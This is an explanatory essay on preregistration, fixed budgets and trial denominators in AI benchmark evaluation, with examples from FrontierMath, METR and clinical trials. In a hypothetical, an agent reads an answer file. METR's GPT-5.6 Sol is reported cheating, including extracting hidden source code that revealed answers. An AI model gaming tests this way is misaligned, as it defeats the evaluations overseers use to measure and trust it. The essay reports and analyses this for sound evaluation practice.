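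## What does fixing the denominator in advance add?

Even with a complete ledger, the developer must choose which trials belong together, when the search ends, which measure goes in the headline and which runs to discard. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the scores can pick the most flattering combination without hiding any trials. *Preregistration* means writing down these choices, the hypotheses and the number of trials before any results exist.

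### One ledger, seven success rates

Suppose a finished agent attempts 20 problems. It solves three properly, all among the first eight, and reads the answer file to get a fourth answer accepted. Three runs crash and 13 fail. The developer then retries the 16 problems without an accepted answer, and the agent properly solves three more. The ledger lists all 36 attempts, and every rate in this table is consistent with it.

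| Rule | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts only; crashes and cheating count as failures | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Every attempt counted separately; crashes and cheating count as failures | 6 of 36 | 17% |
| First attempts only; crashed and cheating runs discarded | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| First attempts only; every accepted answer counts | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Solved properly in either attempt | 6 of 20 | 30% |
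| Accepted in either attempt | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| First attempts only, stopping after the eighth problem | 3 of 8 | 38% |

A reader with the ledger can recompute all seven rates, but can't tell which one the developer would have reported if the results had been different. The choice of rate can also reverse a comparison. If the previous agent properly solved four of the 20 problems on its first attempts, the new agent is worse by that measure, at 15% against 20%, but it looks much better if only the new agent gets a second try.

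Real benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the language model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems in each of two runs in 2025, but not the same six. Its success rate was 13% per run, or 17% if a solution in either run counts.

Deciding when to stop based on the results also produces false positives. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a developer compares them with an ordinary 5% significance test after each fifth of the tasks, stopping as soon as the difference is significant. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The chance is also about 14% if the developer runs all the tasks and then chooses the best of three independent measures. Neither practice involves trying an extra candidate, so a correction based on the number of candidates would miss both.

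### What a protocol for a loop has to fix

A preregistration for a self-improving loop can fix everything in advance except the winning candidate, which the loop has not written yet. The examples below are for a loop that edits an agent's prompt.

| What to fix | Example | Choice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates or budget | 200 scored candidates | Searching until something works |
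| Selection data | The same 500 tasks in every round | Switching to tasks that suit the candidate |
| Test data | 1,000 other tasks, scored once for the original agent and once for the final one | Trying several finished agents on the test |
| Measure | Share of tasks solved on the first attempt within five minutes | Choosing among accuracy, speed and repeated attempts |
| Promotion rule | Paired test with p below 0.01 on the selection set | Relaxing the threshold for a favourite |
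| Stopping rule | Stop only when the budget runs out | Stopping after a lucky score |
| Failed and disqualified runs | Cheating and crashes caused by the agent count as failures; a run stopped by a hardware fault starts again | Discarding only the inconvenient runs |
| Final claim | The final agent beats the original on the test data, with p below 0.05 | Changing the hypothesis to fit the result |
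| Result if the test fails | "No improvement found", with the estimated gain and its margin of error | Leaving the search unreported |

The last row is easy to leave out. If a failed test isn't a reportable result, the developer has a reason to keep searching until something passes. Gençay's frozen protocol dealt with this by letting a search end with "no certifiable discovery".

Readers can conclude little from "no improvement found" if the test was too small to detect one, so the plan should also state the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. With 1,000 test tasks and two versions that get different results on a tenth of them, the measured gain has a standard error of about one percentage point. A one-sided 5% test then has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points. A developer who expects a gain of one point needs about six times as many tasks for the same chance of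 detecting it.

### Why a single named candidate needs almost no correction

A loop tries 100 new prompts on the earlier agent, which solves half of its problems. The developer freezes the winning prompt and runs it on 100 fresh problems. If that prompt is no better than the original, the agent has a 4.4% chance of solving 59 or more, which is below the usual 5% threshold. This final test has a denominator of one, because only the winning prompt is tested and the fresh problems played no part in choosing it. The chance would therefore still be 4.4% if the loop had tried a million prompts.

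On the selection set, a Bonferroni correction for 100 prompts would require a score of 67. A prompt with a true success rate of 60% would reach 67 only about 9% of the time, but it would reach 59 on the fresh problems about 62% of the time. Naming the candidate in advance therefore makes a real improvement much easier to confirm, apart from any extra weight a successful prediction deserves.

Some correction is still necessary if the plan names several hypotheses. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had five main ones and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of hypotheses, so its smallest p-value rose from 0.054 to 0.27. A developer can avoid this penalty by fixing the order of the tests and stopping at the first one that fails. The developer can then make a false claim only by getting a false positive on the first false hypothesis in the list, and the chance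 of that is at most 5%.

The denominator also includes tests preregistered in separate plans. If a developer preregisters tests of twenty worthless changes, each in its own plan, and publishes only the one successful test, the denominator is still twenty.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have the longest experience with declaring outcomes in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

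All of the later trials had entered their outcomes in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Without a registered outcome, investigators could measure several things and present whichever improved as the main result. Of the 25 registered trials, two found a significant benefit on their main outcome, and 12 found one on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to present that other measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on whether the two trials are among the 12.

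But registration coincides exactly with publication date, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos was 60% before 2000 and 64% after. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall.

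Their data give two further reasons for caution. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had started before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so they must have registered partway through. Treatment also significantly reduced deaths from any cause in five of the earlier trials and none of the later ones. The numbers are small, but if the difference is real, registration probably doesn't explain it, because investigators can't easily redefine death.

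Large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but these trials can't show how much.

### Psychology papers accepted before their results

Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration called a *registered report*. Reviewers judge the question and the methods, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

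The 96% is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, a common target, only 80% of the results would be positive. With the same chance of detection and a 5% false-positive rate, 44% positive results would mean that about half the hypotheses were true.

Registered reports both restrict the choice of analysis and guarantee that a null result gets published. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could explain the lower rate of positive results. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would lower the rate even if everyone reported honestly.

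Two other comparisons found smaller gaps. According to *Preregistration in practice*, Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of others, while Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. Both teams counted ordinary preregistrations together with registered reports, so the smaller gaps could mean that preregistration lowers the rate of positive results less when publication isn't guaranteed. But the rate for papers without preregistration ranges from 66% to 96% across the three comparisons, so the teams must have sampled or counted differently. All three found a lower rate of positive results among preregistered papers, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

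### Two solved problems or five

AI companies have announced solutions to several open mathematics problems, usually without disclosing how many problems their systems attempted. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call these announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark consists of 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Before the evaluation, Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

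Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per conjecture with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI also made many extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures.

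| Rule | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, for at most $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| The same run, including a solution that cost $405 | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Solved in any attempt | 5 of 68 | 7.4% |
| Every completed attempt counted separately | 14 of about 200 | 7% |

The $405 solution shows the value of fixing a budget in advance. OpenAI had not published the model's prices, so the evaluation software used those of an older model that cost about half as much, which gave every attempt a larger budget than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs at the actual prices and excluded this third solution because it exceeded the $300 limit. They made the correction after seeing the result, but the limit left them little choice about how to make it. The correction is imperfect because the model saw the wrong remaining budget while it worked and might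 have paced itself differently with the right one.

Reporting only the total of five also leaves out a large difference in cost per solved conjecture. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture it solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five. They included 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts at 56 other conjectures.

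All five solutions stand, because lucky selection can't make a false proof true. The denominator matters for measuring how often the model succeeds at a given price. The extra attempts suggest that the official score is quite stable. The model solved the two counted conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them, always for less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more than that. Another run with the same limit would therefore probably solve the same two.

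By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), groups the solutions by whether they came from the official runs, Epoch AI's extra attempts or outsiders. The 17 solutions can't be turned into a success rate for any model, because they come from different systems with different budgets and an unknown number of failures.

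### When runs break the rules

How researchers treat disqualified runs can matter more than any other choice. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

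| How cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the standard rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than twenty times as high.

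Each rule depends on a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding them assumes that cheating was unrelated to task difficulty. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a high time horizon.

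METR's standard rule kept it from having to choose a headline number after seeing all three estimates, but METR doesn't consider any of them robust. A protocol should therefore fix one treatment of cheating for the headline number and commit the developer to reporting the results under the others. If the results differ as much as METR's did, readers should conclude that the test didn't measure the model's ability.

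### 545 trials or 1,620

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* shows how preregistration works alongside a trial ledger. The paper tests whether AI models that read company news can predict share prices. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and selection rules before analysing any data, and chose models and settings using prices from 2025. They then recorded a hash of the plan and the analysis code. A software lock released the 2026 results only after checking that hash, and it logged every access.

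The model the researchers had selected did much worse on the 2026 data. The average correlation between its ranking of the shares and their actual moves that day fell from 0.065 to 0.020, and the results supported none of the five main hypotheses.

The researchers corrected their preregistered strategies for only the 545 trials then in the ledger, because later trials couldn't have influenced strategies they had already fixed and tested. They corrected the strategies they explored afterwards for all 1,620 trials.

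Even a count of 545 trials is stricter than necessary, because many of them were choices made on the 2025 data, and selecting on that data can't inflate the 2026 results. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the count. Nine of the ten main strategies based on the models lost money after costs. The tenth had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.50, which over 139 trading days is only about 1.1 standard errors above zero, so it would have failed a 5% significance test even if it had been the only strategy named in advance.

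The exploratory work produced more impressive backtests. The researchers examined 75 combinations of a model and a condition, such as the type of news or the day, and eight passed a strict rule on the 2025 data. Strategies based on these eight had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs. On the 2026 data, five of the eight signals changed sign, and all the strategies lost money after costs.

### Objections to preregistration

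Developers of open-ended systems can set a protocol in advance even though the proposer writes each candidate after seeing earlier results. The protocol doesn't need a list of candidates, only a budget, fixed data, fixed rules and a commitment to freeze one system before anyone opens the test set. The unit of the budget needs some thought, as the trouble with GPT-6 Astra's prices showed. A limit on the amount of text the model processes would have avoided that problem, but it would make models with different prices harder to compare.

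A more serious objection is that a developer can ignore the plan or write it after seeing the results. Developers often record code changes as time-stamped commits, but these prove little if the developer controls the clock and the only copy. Publishing a hash of the plan shows that the plan existed by a certain date, and readers can then compare the plan with the final report. The hash doesn't prove that the developer hadn't already looked at the test data, or that there were no other plans.

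The best protection is for someone else to keep the test set, score one frozen system and record every request. Kaggle does part of this by hiding the test answers from contestants. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, the researchers managed the lock on the test data themselves, so readers have to trust them to some extent. They disclose that their AI research assistant had already looked at two statistics from the test period, and that this influenced the exploratory work.

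Researchers can still change a plan they fixed in advance. The same researchers had intended to exclude models that could recognise companies from news with the names removed. All the leading commercial models failed that check, but the researchers kept three as comparisons. They logged this decision before unlocking the 2026 results and labelled the three models as having failed, so readers who would have excluded them can ignore them.

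Some researchers worry that preregistration discourages exploration, since the most valuable finding may be one nobody planned to look for. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that offers a little evidence against this. In it, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and rated the registered reports as equally novel and creative, and more rigorous. However, the study covered only finished papers, so it couldn't measure how many ideas researchers dropped because they didn't fit a plan.

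The usual answer is to allow any amount of exploration, label the results as exploratory and confirm the promising ones on fresh data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* does the first two and plans the third. It turns two of its exploratory patterns into hypotheses for a new test, which will use only news published after the commercial models' release. One hypothesis is that the most confident forecasts go with larger overnight price moves in the predicted direction. The plan requires at least three months of new data, so exploring freely means waiting before claiming anything.
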